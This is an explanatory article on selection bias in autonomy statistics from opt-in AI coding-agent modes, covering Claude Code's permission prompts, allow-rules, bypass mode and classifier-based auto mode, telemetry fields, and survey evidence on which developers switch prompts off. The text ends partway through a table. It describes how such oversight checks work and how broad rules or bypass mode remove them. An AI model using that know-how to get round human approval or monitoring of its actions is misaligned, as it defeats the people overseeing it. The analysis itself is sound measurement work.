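# Selection bias in autonomy statistics from opt-in AI agent modes

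## Permission modes, usage records and what selection bias is

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Companies that build agents keep records of how people use them. In 2026 two of the largest, Anthropic and OpenAI, published statistics from those records on how independently their agents work. The statistics cover how long an agent runs before it stops, how many actions follow from one instruction, and how often people let it act without approving each step. They are among the few public measurements of how much autonomy people give agents in ordinary work.

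The people whose usage is counted in autonomy statistics chose to use the product. Many also chose a setting that lets the agent act alone, and they chose which tasks to give it. An average over those people and tasks can differ substantially from an average over developers in general, or over the tasks that the same developers prefer to supervise. Statisticians call this kind of error selection bias. Tracing it requires knowing what the settings do and what the records contain.

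### One task, five ways of granting permission

Most of the published detail is about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs in a terminal, a code editor or a desktop app. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a program that fails its tests. The agent reads some source files, edits one, runs the tests with `npm test`, and pushes the corrected file to a shared repository.

Under manual approval, the person decides on each consequential step. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can read files inside the project without approval, but it shows a permission prompt before most edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network requests. For `npm test`, the prompt displays the command and offers a plain yes, a no, and a yes that also stops future prompts for commands of that form. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users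 accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Both rates cover only actions that still trigger a prompt, so they exclude commands the developer has already permanently approved.

When a developer picks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves that approval as an allow-rule in a settings file and applies it to every later session in the same repository, according to Anthropic. Users can also write allow-rules by hand, along with rules that forbid an action or always force a prompt, both of which override an allow-rule. A person has still approved a command that runs under an allow-rule, but they did so earlier and for a class of commands. A rule for `npm test` covers little, whereas a rule for `python` covers any program the agent writes in that language, including one that deletes files or sends data elsewhere.

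Bypass mode turns off permission prompts. The user has to enable it when starting the session and, the first time, accept a warning about responsibility for what follows. Then the edit, the test run and the push all go ahead as soon as the model proposes them, so in effect the model determines which actions run. There are a few exceptions. For example, a command that would delete the user's home directory still brings up a prompt by default, as does any action for which the user has written a rule requiring one.

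Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced another option, auto mode, in March 2026, initially as an opt-in research preview. A second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, though many never reach it. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then lets through read-only actions and most edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. In the example, the file edit passes without review, and the test command goes to the classifier unless a narrow allow-rule covers it. By default the classifier permits an ordinary push to the repository in use and blocks a forced push, which can overwrite other people's work. Broad rules such as the one for `python` stop applying while auto mode is on, because they would let commands skip the classifier. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking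 the user for approval.

A developer who starts a background agent turns to something else and isn't there to answer prompts, so permissions have to be set beforehand. Non-interactive runs of Claude Code, the kind a developer launches from a script, currently default to manual mode, in which the software refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or the developer's own program grants it. The developer can instead start the run in auto mode. If the classifier then repeatedly blocks an action, that action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of the work. The term "background" therefore doesn't specify who or what approves the agent's actions, and two figures on background agents may cover quite different degrees of freedom.

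### Opting in is several decisions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used "auto-approve" for sessions that ran without any manual approval, and found that their share rose with users' experience. The data came from late 2025 and early 2026, when the default settings required approval for each action. Auto mode didn't exist yet, so no classifier checked actions in the auto-approved sessions. Sessions in today's auto mode may also run without manual approval, but a classifier checks their riskier actions. Treating the February share and a later figure for auto mode as one trend therefore mixes unsupervised sessions with machine-supervised ones.

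There is also no single setting that separates users who have opted in from those who have not. Anthropic reported for June 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing shell commands, that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The opt-in rate therefore depends on which definition is used, and the last figure is a share of sessions, not users.

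The bypass-mode figure is a quarter of sessions, not necessarily a quarter of users, because a developer who opens ten sessions a day counts ten times as much as one who opens a single session. The 62% combines a developer who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` with one who has run everything unprompted for months, and Anthropic does not separate the two. Anthropic also does not report how much this group overlaps with the people who wrote rules by hand, so the percentages cannot be added up.

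The 49.5% figure does not show how broad the rules are. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command outright and that another 43% have rules for interpreters such as `python`, which it regards as essentially equivalent. If those are percentages of all active command-line users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removes most of the protection, but if they are percentages of the rule-writers, about half did. The wording permits both readings, though the first seems more natural. The share of users with such a rule was also growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, so any figure would be out of date within a few months.

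Manual mode is a poor measure of close supervision. A developer in manual mode with a few broad allow rules can go all day with hardly any permission prompts. Sorting sessions by mode alone will still classify that developer's sessions as supervised.

### What telemetry records

Telemetry is usage data that a product collects automatically. Anthropic documents the telemetry that Claude Code can export to a customer's own monitoring system. The company's internal telemetry is separate and may differ. The export records every session start, user prompt (with the text redacted by default), completed tool call and its duration, permission decision, and change of permission mode.

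The entry for a permission decision includes its source, but the source categories are coarse. When the developer in the example clicks "yes" for `npm test`, the source is a one-time approval by the user. The source is "config" when an allow-rule lets the command through, when bypass mode does, and when the action was a harmless file read that never needed approval. An analyst who counts "config" entries as autonomy combines all three cases, and has to work out the mode from other entries to separate them. Some newer software exports more detail. For Cowork, an agent product in its desktop app, Anthropic lists the permission mode and the classifier's verdict among the exported fields.

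Companies compute a few statistics from these records, including the share of sessions that are auto-approved and turn length. Turn length is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. In the February study, Anthropic found a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. As Anthropic acknowledges, turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model completes the same work in a shorter turn.

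The number of actions per prompt does not depend on speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people and found that each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

A fourth common statistic is the number of agents a person runs at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures this for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. The measure is each user's peak number of turns running at the same time in separate threads during the week before June 11, 2026, ignoring overlaps of 30 seconds or less. Among users on personal plans, 63.9% never had two turns running together, compared with 67.4% on business plans. Within OpenAI, only 10.7% of staff ran no more than one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five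 or more at some point. The paper also totals each person's agent runtime over a day. The median for OpenAI employees was 2.5 hours, and the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible only with several agents working in parallel.

Nine days before that week ended, Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that more than 60% of Codex users run more than one task at the same time at some point during the day. In the weekly count, about a third of outside users did. If both figures describe the same people, the daily share should be lower, because a shorter window should catch fewer overlaps. But they may well describe different groups, since people who open Codex on a given day are likely to be heavier users than people who open it at least once in a week. A different rule for what counts as a running task could also explain the gap.

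### Selection bias and what it is not

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from whichever patients they could examine, and their terms also apply to statistics on AI agents. The tutorial *Cross‐Sectional Studies* by Baumeister, Kocher and colleagues (2026) defines the target population as the full group to whom the findings are supposed to apply, specified by person, place and time. For agent statistics, the definition must also specify the tasks.

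Selection bias is the error that arises when the way cases enter a sample is related to the quantity being measured. A sample of people who switched on a mode that removes interruptions would probably give a biased average turn length, because wanting long uninterrupted turns is a likely reason for switching it on. Having too many left-handed developers in a sample would probably not distort that average. Baumeister and colleagues also list a second sense of the term, for studies of cause and effect, in which selection distorts the estimated link between an exposure and an outcome. That sense matters when someone compares autonomous sessions with supervised ones and attributes the difference to the mode.

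Whether a statistic has selection bias depends on the target population. Telemetry from every Claude Code session in January 2026 would be a census of those sessions. But a figure from that telemetry, used as an estimate for all programmers who use agents, is biased if people who chose Claude Code give their agents more or less freedom than people who chose something else. A larger sample does not remove this bias. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* criticizes common definitions of selection bias for considering only how subjects get into a study and overlooking the selection that shaped the population earlier. The criticism fits agent data well because much of the sorting happens when people sign up, change their settings or cancel, before any analyst draws a sample.

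Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias that occurs when the data include only people who stayed. For example, an analyst who computes the auto-approval rate among people with several hundred sessions will miss a developer who tried bypass mode, lost a day's work and went back to writing code by hand.

Selection bias concerns who is in the data, while measurement error concerns whether the recorded values are right, a distinction *Studies of prevalence* also makes for medical surveys. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude judge from the context of individual tool calls whether a human was involved, and manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. That measurement error would remain even if the sample included every agent in the world. Selection bias can distort a result even when every recorded value is correct. For example, if people save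 bypass mode for long jobs, the average turn length in bypass-mode sessions will be too high as an estimate for all sessions.

Changing a default setting can also change a statistic without any bias in the sample. When Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode on several plans in August 2026, a developer on one of those plans who never touched the settings could count as a manual-approval user in July and an autonomous user in September. The records for both months are accurate and include the same person. Defaults do affect selection indirectly, because they determine who has to act to join the autonomous group. Under an opt-in setting, that group consists of people who sought out the autonomous mode.

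Selection happens at four points, and the developer with the failing tests passes all of them and is counted in a published figure. First, the user must turn on an autonomous mode. Second, the user must be willing to hand over the task, and a repair that tests can verify is easier to hand over than a change to a live payment system. Third, the user must still be using the product during the period under study. Fourth, the session must be recorded and kept in the analysis. If the developer had launched the same repair from a script, Anthropic would have excluded it from the count of actions per prompt, along with all other non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

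## How opting in changes an average

The average for an autonomous mode includes only users who switch it on. The effect on the average depends on how many people opt in and whether they would let their agents work longer than other users would.

### The covariance formula

Take all users of a coding agent as the target population. Let Y be the autonomy that a user would show with the mode on, measured here as average turn length in minutes. Let D be 1 for a user who opts in and 0 for a user who stays out, and let p be the share who opt in. E[Y] is then the average of Y over all users. E[Y | D=1] is the average over the people who opted in, which is the figure a company can compute from its telemetry. The gap between the two is the bias:

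E[Y | D=1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, D) / p

The covariance, Cov(Y, D), is positive if people with long turns opt in more often than others, and negative if they opt in less often. By definition, it equals E[YD] − E[Y]E[D]. YD is zero for everyone who stays out, so its average over all users is p times the average of Y among those who opted in. The average of D is p, so the covariance is p times the bias. Dividing by p gives the formula.

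Telemetry alone is not enough to calculate the right-hand side, because Y is unobserved for people who don't opt in. A developer who approves actions by hand leaves plenty of records, but they describe an agent working with permission prompts on, not what the same developer would have done with the prompts off. Economists who study migration have the same problem. Hotz (2011) points out in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* that a researcher sees a worker's wage in the home country or in the new one, never in both. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the point for health surveys, where researchers can calculate the correlation behind the bias only by comparing a survey with an outside benchmark. For an autonomous mode, the benchmark would be the average turn length with the mode on for everybody, which can't be measured while people choose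 for themselves.

If opting in is unrelated to Y, the covariance and the bias are both zero. A company could arrange this by switching the mode on for a random fifth of accounts. Apart from chance, the average turn length in that fifth would match the average that all users would show. The average would also be undistorted if users opted in for reasons unrelated to how they work, though few such reasons come to mind.

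Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the same identity for any dataset, however it came about. It is exact and needs no assumptions beyond correctly recorded values. Meng also rewrote it in a form that separates the causes:

bias = ρ × √((1 − p)/p) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between Y and D, and σ is the standard deviation of Y, a measure of how much users differ. The formula includes the share of users who opted in but not their number, so a larger sample with the same share and correlation has the same bias. Even a tiny correlation can make a large sample much less accurate. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting a voting preference in a large US election survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample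 of 400.

The possible bias is largest when few people participate. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, applied the formula to surveys that anyone could join and calculated the worst case, in which the correlation is perfect. At a 70% response rate, the largest possible bias is 0.65 standard deviations. For a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 people filled in, or 1.3% of the country's adults, it is 8.6 standard deviations. The actual bias may be far smaller.

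### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent has 1,000 users, of whom 200 are experts and 800 are novices. The mode is off by default, and 60% of the experts and 10% of the novices switch it on. That makes 120 experts and 80 novices, so p is 0.2. With the mode on, an expert's turns last 20 minutes on average and a novice's last 5. Experts hold 10 sessions a week and novices hold 2. For simplicity, each session is a single turn.

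The 200 people who opted in average 14 minutes, counting each person once. If everyone switched the mode on, the average would be 8 minutes, because four users in five are novices. The opt-in average is therefore 6 minutes too high, and the formula gives the same bias. The average of YD over all 1,000 users is 2.8, and E[Y] times p is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the covariance is 1.2. Dividing by p = 0.2 gives 6 minutes.

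Companies often average over sessions, which pushes the figure up further. The 120 experts produce 1,200 sessions a week and the 80 novices produce 160, so experts are 60% of the people who opted in but account for 88% of the sessions. As a result, the average opted-in session lasts 18.2 minutes.

Even the 8-minute average covers only the tasks that people would choose to hand over. Suppose these are half of each user's tasks, and the user now does the other half with manual approval. If the mode covered those tasks too, turns on them would be half as long, 10 minutes for experts and 2.5 for novices. The average over all users and all tasks would then be 6 minutes.

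| What the average covers | Minutes per turn |
|---|---|
| Sessions of users who opted in | 18.2 |
| Users who opted in | 14 |
| Sessions of all users, if everyone switched on | 13.3 |
| All users, if everyone switched on | 8 |
| All users, if the mode also covered the tasks now done manually | 6 |

The highest figure is three times the lowest, and which one is right depends on the target population. For planning the autonomous mode's server capacity, 18.2 is correct because the planner needs to know how long the turns now running will last. As an estimate of how long the agent would work alone for a typical user, 18.2 is more than double the correct figure. The third row, 13.3, helps isolate the effect of opting in because it counts sessions, as 18.2 does. Comparing 18.2 with 8 mixes that effect with the change from counting sessions to counting users.

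The bias can grow as more people opt in, although it must reach zero once everyone has. Suppose the remaining 80 experts also switch the mode on while no novice changes their setting, so that only novices remain opted out. The share who opt in rises from 20% to 28%, the average per opted-in user rises from 14 to 15.7 minutes, and the bias grows from 6 to 7.7 minutes. Bethlehem raised the same concern about web surveys: as internet access spreads, the shrinking group without it may differ more and more from everyone else.

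### How concentrated real usage is

The experts in the example hold five times as many sessions as the novices, and real usage may well be more lopsided. Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that over four weeks in 2026, the top 10% of Cursor's users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The average user in the top tenth therefore consumed roughly 17 times as many tokens as the average user outside it, so any statistic that weights users by tokens mostly describes the top tenth.

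Lines of code are just as concentrated. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that, in Cursor's figures from spring 2026, the median user generated about 700 lines a week, the 90th percentile close to 9,000, and the top 1% between 30,000 and 40,000.

Giving heavy users more weight changes the average because they work differently from other users. Hollick found that 86.6% of Cursor's most engaged users had started a new agent chat while at least one other agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. The relative gap was wider for chats started while two or more agents were running, at 40.4% against 3.1%. Hollick suggests that the most engaged users may offer an early view of how others will work, but they are over-represented in an average meant to describe present use.

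Part of this contrast may come from how Cursor groups its users. In a related comparison, Cursor grouped people by how many tokens they used in the agent panel. On June 29, 2026, 81% of power users and 15% of the median band used subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts. Running several agents at once uses more tokens, so some people will be in the top group because they run agents in parallel. Grouping people by days of use might show a smaller gap. A token-weighted average would still be biased, because it gives extra weight to people who run agents in parallel.

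Counting each user once removes the weighting by sessions, but heavy users are still over-represented if the period is short. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 200 users, half of them heavy users who visit every day and half with a 50% chance of visiting each day. A one-day sample includes about 150 users, two-thirds of them heavy users. In their model, doubling the length of the period reduces the bias by only about half. Each novice in the invented example has two sessions a week, and so would be missing from most one-day counts.

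### Selection on expected gain

The opt-in rates in the invented example are given, but economists have a standard account of where such rates come from. In 1951, A. D. Roy described workers who each have some skill at both hunting and fishing and choose whichever pays them better. The hunters are therefore not a random sample of workers, and their average catch is a poor guide to what the fishermen would catch if they hunted.

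A developer deciding whether to use an autonomous mode makes a similar comparison, and opts in if the time they expect to save by not answering prompts outweighs the risk of having to repair what an unwatched agent did. The formula for the bias still holds, but the sign of the bias now depends on whether the developers with the most to gain also have long turns.

People with long agent turns seem more likely to switch off permission prompts because they have more reason to. A developer who gives the agent a 20-minute job and walks away loses most of the benefit if a prompt stops the work after two minutes. The same prompt delays someone watching a five-minute fix by only a few seconds. The average turn length among people who switch the prompts off will therefore be too high to represent all users.

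Hotz sets out a version of Roy's model with normal distributions, in which the bias equals the correlation between Y and the expected gain, times the standard deviation of Y, times a factor that depends only on the share who opt in. That factor is about 0.8 if half of users opt in, 1.4 if a fifth do and 2.1 if one in twenty does, because people who make a rarer choice are more unusual. A few turns run many times longer than the median, so turn lengths are far from normally distributed, and these factors would suit the logarithm of turn length better than the length in minutes. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that most of the model's broad conclusions still hold if differences in skill follow any log-concave distribution, a wider family that includes the normal.

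People also know things about themselves that no record contains. *Understanding Instrumental Variables in Models with Essential Heterogeneity* (Heckman, Urzua and Vytlacil, 2006) uses "essential heterogeneity" for situations in which people respond differently to a program and decide whether to join knowing at least partly how they will respond. Two developers with the same tenure and programming language can look identical in telemetry, although only one has a test suite good enough to catch an agent's mistakes. That developer is more likely to opt in and to let the agent run. The invented example gave all experts the same turn length, so reweighting the opted-in users to one expert for every four novices would recover the true 8 minutes. If there were essential heterogeneity among the experts, some bias would remain after reweighting.

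### When the bias is negative

The bias can be positive or negative. Suppose the novices in the example find the prompts useless because they can't judge a shell command anyway, while the experts read each prompt and want to keep them. If 60% of novices and 10% of experts opt in, the average among opted-in users is 5.6 minutes, 2.4 minutes below the true average of 8.

The people with the most to gain do not always opt in. In *Who benefits from universal child care?*, Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues (2018) studied a German preschool program and found that children who would gain less were more likely to attend, a pattern they call reverse selection on gains. Children from disadvantaged families were less likely to attend but gained more, because they did worse when they stayed at home. Something similar could happen with agents if the developers who would benefit most from an autonomous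 mode have never heard of it or work for an employer that blocks it.

Research on coding agents has already shown a negative bias. In August 2025, the AI evaluation group METR (2026) began an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. Participants listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. METR had found in early 2025 that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned and 4% less for 47 new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect.

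METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. In the formula, Y is the speedup, D is 1 for a task that enters the study, and the two are negatively correlated. The evidence for this correlation comes from surveys and interviews, because nobody timed the missing tasks. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably kept some people away regardless of their views on AI. METR expects the bias to be limited because the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks.

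The developers who stayed out of METR's study are probably over-represented in telemetry from autonomous modes. Someone who won't do a task without AI is likely to turn off permission prompts, so the preference that makes METR's speedup estimate too low would also tend to make a company's average turn length too high.

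## Who turns on autonomous modes

Companies tend to describe people who let agents run alone as experienced users, but "experienced" covers at least four traits. Tenure is how long, or for how many sessions, someone has used the product. Expertise is how well they understand the task they give the agent. Intensity is how much they use the agent in a typical week, and risk tolerance is how readily they accept the chance of a costly mistake. A database administrator in their first week with Claude Code may have plenty of expertise, while a hobbyist who has opened it every evening for a year may have little, and either may be cautious or reckless.

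An analyst correcting an opt-in average can easily reweight the sample by tenure, because every product records when an account was opened, but that won't correct for a surplus of risk-takers.

### Tenure and intensity in Claude Code

The best-known evidence on tenure comes from Anthropic's February study. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, and the share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds with use, but notes that part of it may come from people who wanted more freedom all along and took a while to change the default settings.

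Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A developer who approves each action can redirect the agent at the next permission prompt, but one who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt it. Anthropic therefore thinks experienced users supervise differently, stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving everything beforehand. That is plausible, but the auto-approval and interruption curves would look the same if some long-standing users auto-approved everything while others approved by hand and interrupted often. Anthropic also suggests experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

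Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This decline doesn't contradict the rising curve, because it is measured per session rather than per turn and over calendar time rather than user tenure, but it does suggest that frequent interruption is an unreliable sign of an experienced user.

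Both curves plot behavior against the number of sessions, which mixes how long people have used Claude Code with how heavily they use it. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the results 152 days later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day. Someone who opened Claude Code twice a week would have had fewer than 50 sessions by the end and would still have counted as a newer user. The far end of the curve therefore describes extremely heavy users with at most five months of experience. The rise from 20% to 40% may be due as much to heavy use as to time with the product, and some of it may come from cautious users leaving early.

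### Expertise at the task

For its June study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had Claude read each transcript and rate the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating applies to the task, so a senior engineer asking their first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by knowing exactly which reconciliation rules a script has to enforce.

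In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output. In a typical expert session, each prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the estimated value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Expert is four steps above novice, so in otherwise similar sessions an expert's prompt would lead to about 41% more actions than a novice's, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

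Most of the raw gap is therefore associated with what experts work on, when they do it and which model they use. The smaller figure is better for judging whether skill by itself lengthens an agent's run, but the raw gap matters more for the bias in an opt-in average, because experts who opt in use the agent for their usual tasks.

Even the 9% may partly reflect how expertise is rated. The classifier rates users as more expert when they ask the agent to verify its work, and verifying adds actions. The gradient also describes what happens after a user sends a prompt, so it doesn't show whether experts are more likely to turn off permission prompts.

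Anthropic found verified success in 15% of novice sessions and in 28% to 33% of those rated intermediate or above when it compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. A Roy model would predict more opting in among people with at least a working grasp of the task, since an unwatched agent is more likely to give them something usable. Experts who want to keep the approval prompts because they can judge them would weaken this pattern.

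### Long-tenure users who delegate less

Evidence from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, suggests the opposite. In its March *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely (by 8.7 percentage points, according to The Decoder) to hand over a task with a bare instruction. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested that automated use might be more typical of experienced, sophisticated users, but it now says the new result counts against that idea.

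Both findings can be right because they measure different things. A developer can auto-approve every action in a session and still send many prompts to refine the result. That session counts as highly autonomous in the February study but would probably count as collaboration under the March definitions. People also spread their work over several products. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from Claude.ai to more automated use through its API, where Claude Code makes up a large share of the traffic. Long-standing users may now delegate mostly there and keep Claude.ai for work that needs some back-and-forth.

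The comparison group in March was also unusual. The sample week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, and the tasks with the newest users included checking sports scores and writing haikus. Checking a score usually takes one instruction and one answer. Anthropic adjusted for task when it compared how often conversations succeeded, but the delegation gap is a difference between raw averages.

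Long programming experience alone doesn't necessarily lead people to stop supervising agents, though the evidence here is a very small survey. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 20 of whom had been programming for at least eight years. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and just two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected came up.

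### Colleagues and first use at Microsoft

Before anyone can choose a permission mode, they have to start using the agent. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines that step for Copilot CLI, a command-line agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The study used personnel records to identify the Microsoft engineers who could have tried the tool, including those who never did, whom a vendor's telemetry cannot show. It excluded engineers with access to Claude Code because they already had an alternative. For each week from January 5 to April 29, 2026, it estimated the odds that an engineer would open Copilot CLI for the first time, comparing people within the same week and the same broad division.

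| Characteristic of the engineer | Compared with | Change in odds of first use |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same manager's manager had used it in the past 14 days | None had | +216% |
| Used Copilot in a code editor on 60 or more days in the 13 weeks before the rollout | No days | +83% |
| Direct manager had used it in the past 14 days | Had not | +82% |
| A quarter or more of regular code-review partners had used it in the past 14 days | None had | +54% |
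| Created two or more pull requests (proposed code changes) a week before the rollout | None | +34% |
| One grade above mid-level | Mid-level | about +22% |
| In their first year at Microsoft | 5 to 15 years | +11% |

An increase of 216% makes the odds about three times as high. If an engineer with no Copilot CLI users in the wider group had a 2% chance of starting in a given week, an engineer with many of them would have a chance of about 6%. Seniority mattered much less. The most junior engineers had odds 13% to 14% below those of mid-level engineers, and managers did not differ detectably from mid-level engineers. Apart from a small increase for new hires, years at the company made no detectable difference. Those years don't measure experience with Copilot CLI, which was new to everyone in the sample. The two measures of intensity in the table, earlier use of Copilot and coding activity,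 predicted first use better than job level or years at the company did.

Murphy-Hill et al. cannot separate the influence of coworkers from the tendency of similar people to work together. If a command-line agent suits a team's work, many members may start using it without persuading each other. A manager who uses the tool may also have told the team to try it.

Sitting near an enthusiast is one of the few reasons for opting in that may have little to do with how long a person's agents would run. If people join for that reason, the covariance between opting in and run length, which causes the selection bias, would be smaller. If they join because their team's work suits agents, the covariance remains. In both cases adopters come in clusters that share a codebase and habits, so a thousand adopters from fifty teams provide less information than a thousand scattered across the company.

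Opening an agent and turning off its permission prompts are separate steps, and a trait that predicts one step may not predict the next. For example, heavy users of Copilot in the code editor were more likely than others to try the command-line version but less likely to keep using it.

### Risk tolerance and permission habits

There is little direct evidence on risk tolerance. Telemetry doesn't record it, and in the studies that measured it, developers described what they would accept, not which settings they used. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers to describe where they wanted AI to play a role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers then placed each answer on a five-level scale, from no AI involvement to full automation.

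In 26% of the answers, the developer would let AI proceed without required approval, which is close to what bypass mode allows. Developers one standard deviation above average in self-rated risk tolerance had 46% higher odds of accepting this (95% confidence interval 3% to 107%). The same difference in experience with AI tools was associated with 29% higher odds. Years of building software and enthusiasm for new technology had no detectable effect. Risk tolerance thus looks at least as important as experience with AI, but the estimate for risk tolerance is imprecise.

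In the main model of Choudhuri and colleagues, the measured traits and task types together explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding a personal baseline for each developer raised this to 49%, so the questionnaire captured little of what makes developers differ. Reweighting an opt-in sample by every trait in the questionnaire could still leave most of the differences between people uncorrected.

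In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them daily, for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Respondents rated how independently they currently let agents work in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and average differences between activities for only 2.1%. The rest includes noise and variation in how individual developers set autonomy across activities.

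The survey also covered seven kinds of action for which an agent may ask permission, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Careful code review, which many people would count as part of expertise, was therefore a poor predictor of how someone handles permission prompts.

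Developers who knew about the dangers tended to be less cautious. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. Heavy, long-standing users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds of often approving actions without close review were still 2.76 times as high in the aware group, with a confidence interval from 1.32 to 5.78.

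Tenure and intensity therefore don't seem to account for the whole difference. Risk tolerance might explain the rest, since some people may know the dangers and accept them. But Wu and colleagues did not measure it, and they suggest that these developers may instead pay less attention to prompts because they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers did not ask about allow-rules, which determine how many prompts a developer sees. For six of the seven kinds of action, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems gave approval without close review more often than other developers did, which is hard to explain if people skip close review simply because little is at stake.

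Some people stop reading prompts because they are tired of them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, 20.6% approved them by default, and 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Others mentioned deadlines. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure and should not by itself count as a preference for less oversight.

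Prompt fatigue gives heavy users an extra reason to turn on autonomous modes. A developer who sees a hundred prompts a day has more reason to turn them off than one who sees five, even if they are equally skilled and cautious. Circumstances also matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Someone who runs bypass mode on a disposable virtual machine may look reckless in telemetry while risking very little. The survey collected too little background information to compare junior with senior staff or users of different tools, so it can't show which people tire of prompts soonest.

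### Why the traits blur among adopters

Data on adopters alone can misrepresent how users' traits are related, even when every trait is measured well. Suppose a product has 1,000 users, half of them are skilled, half are risk-tolerant, and the two traits are independent, so each of the four combinations has 250 people. Either trait is enough to make someone opt in. Skilled people opt in because they can repair whatever goes wrong, and risk-tolerant people opt in because they don't mind if something does. Suppose also that turns last 5 minutes for users with neither trait, and that each trait adds 10 minutes.

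| Group (250 people each) | Opts in | Minutes per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and risk-tolerant | Yes | 25 |
| Skilled and cautious | Yes | 15 |
| Unskilled and risk-tolerant | Yes | 15 |
| Unskilled and cautious | No | 5 with the mode on |

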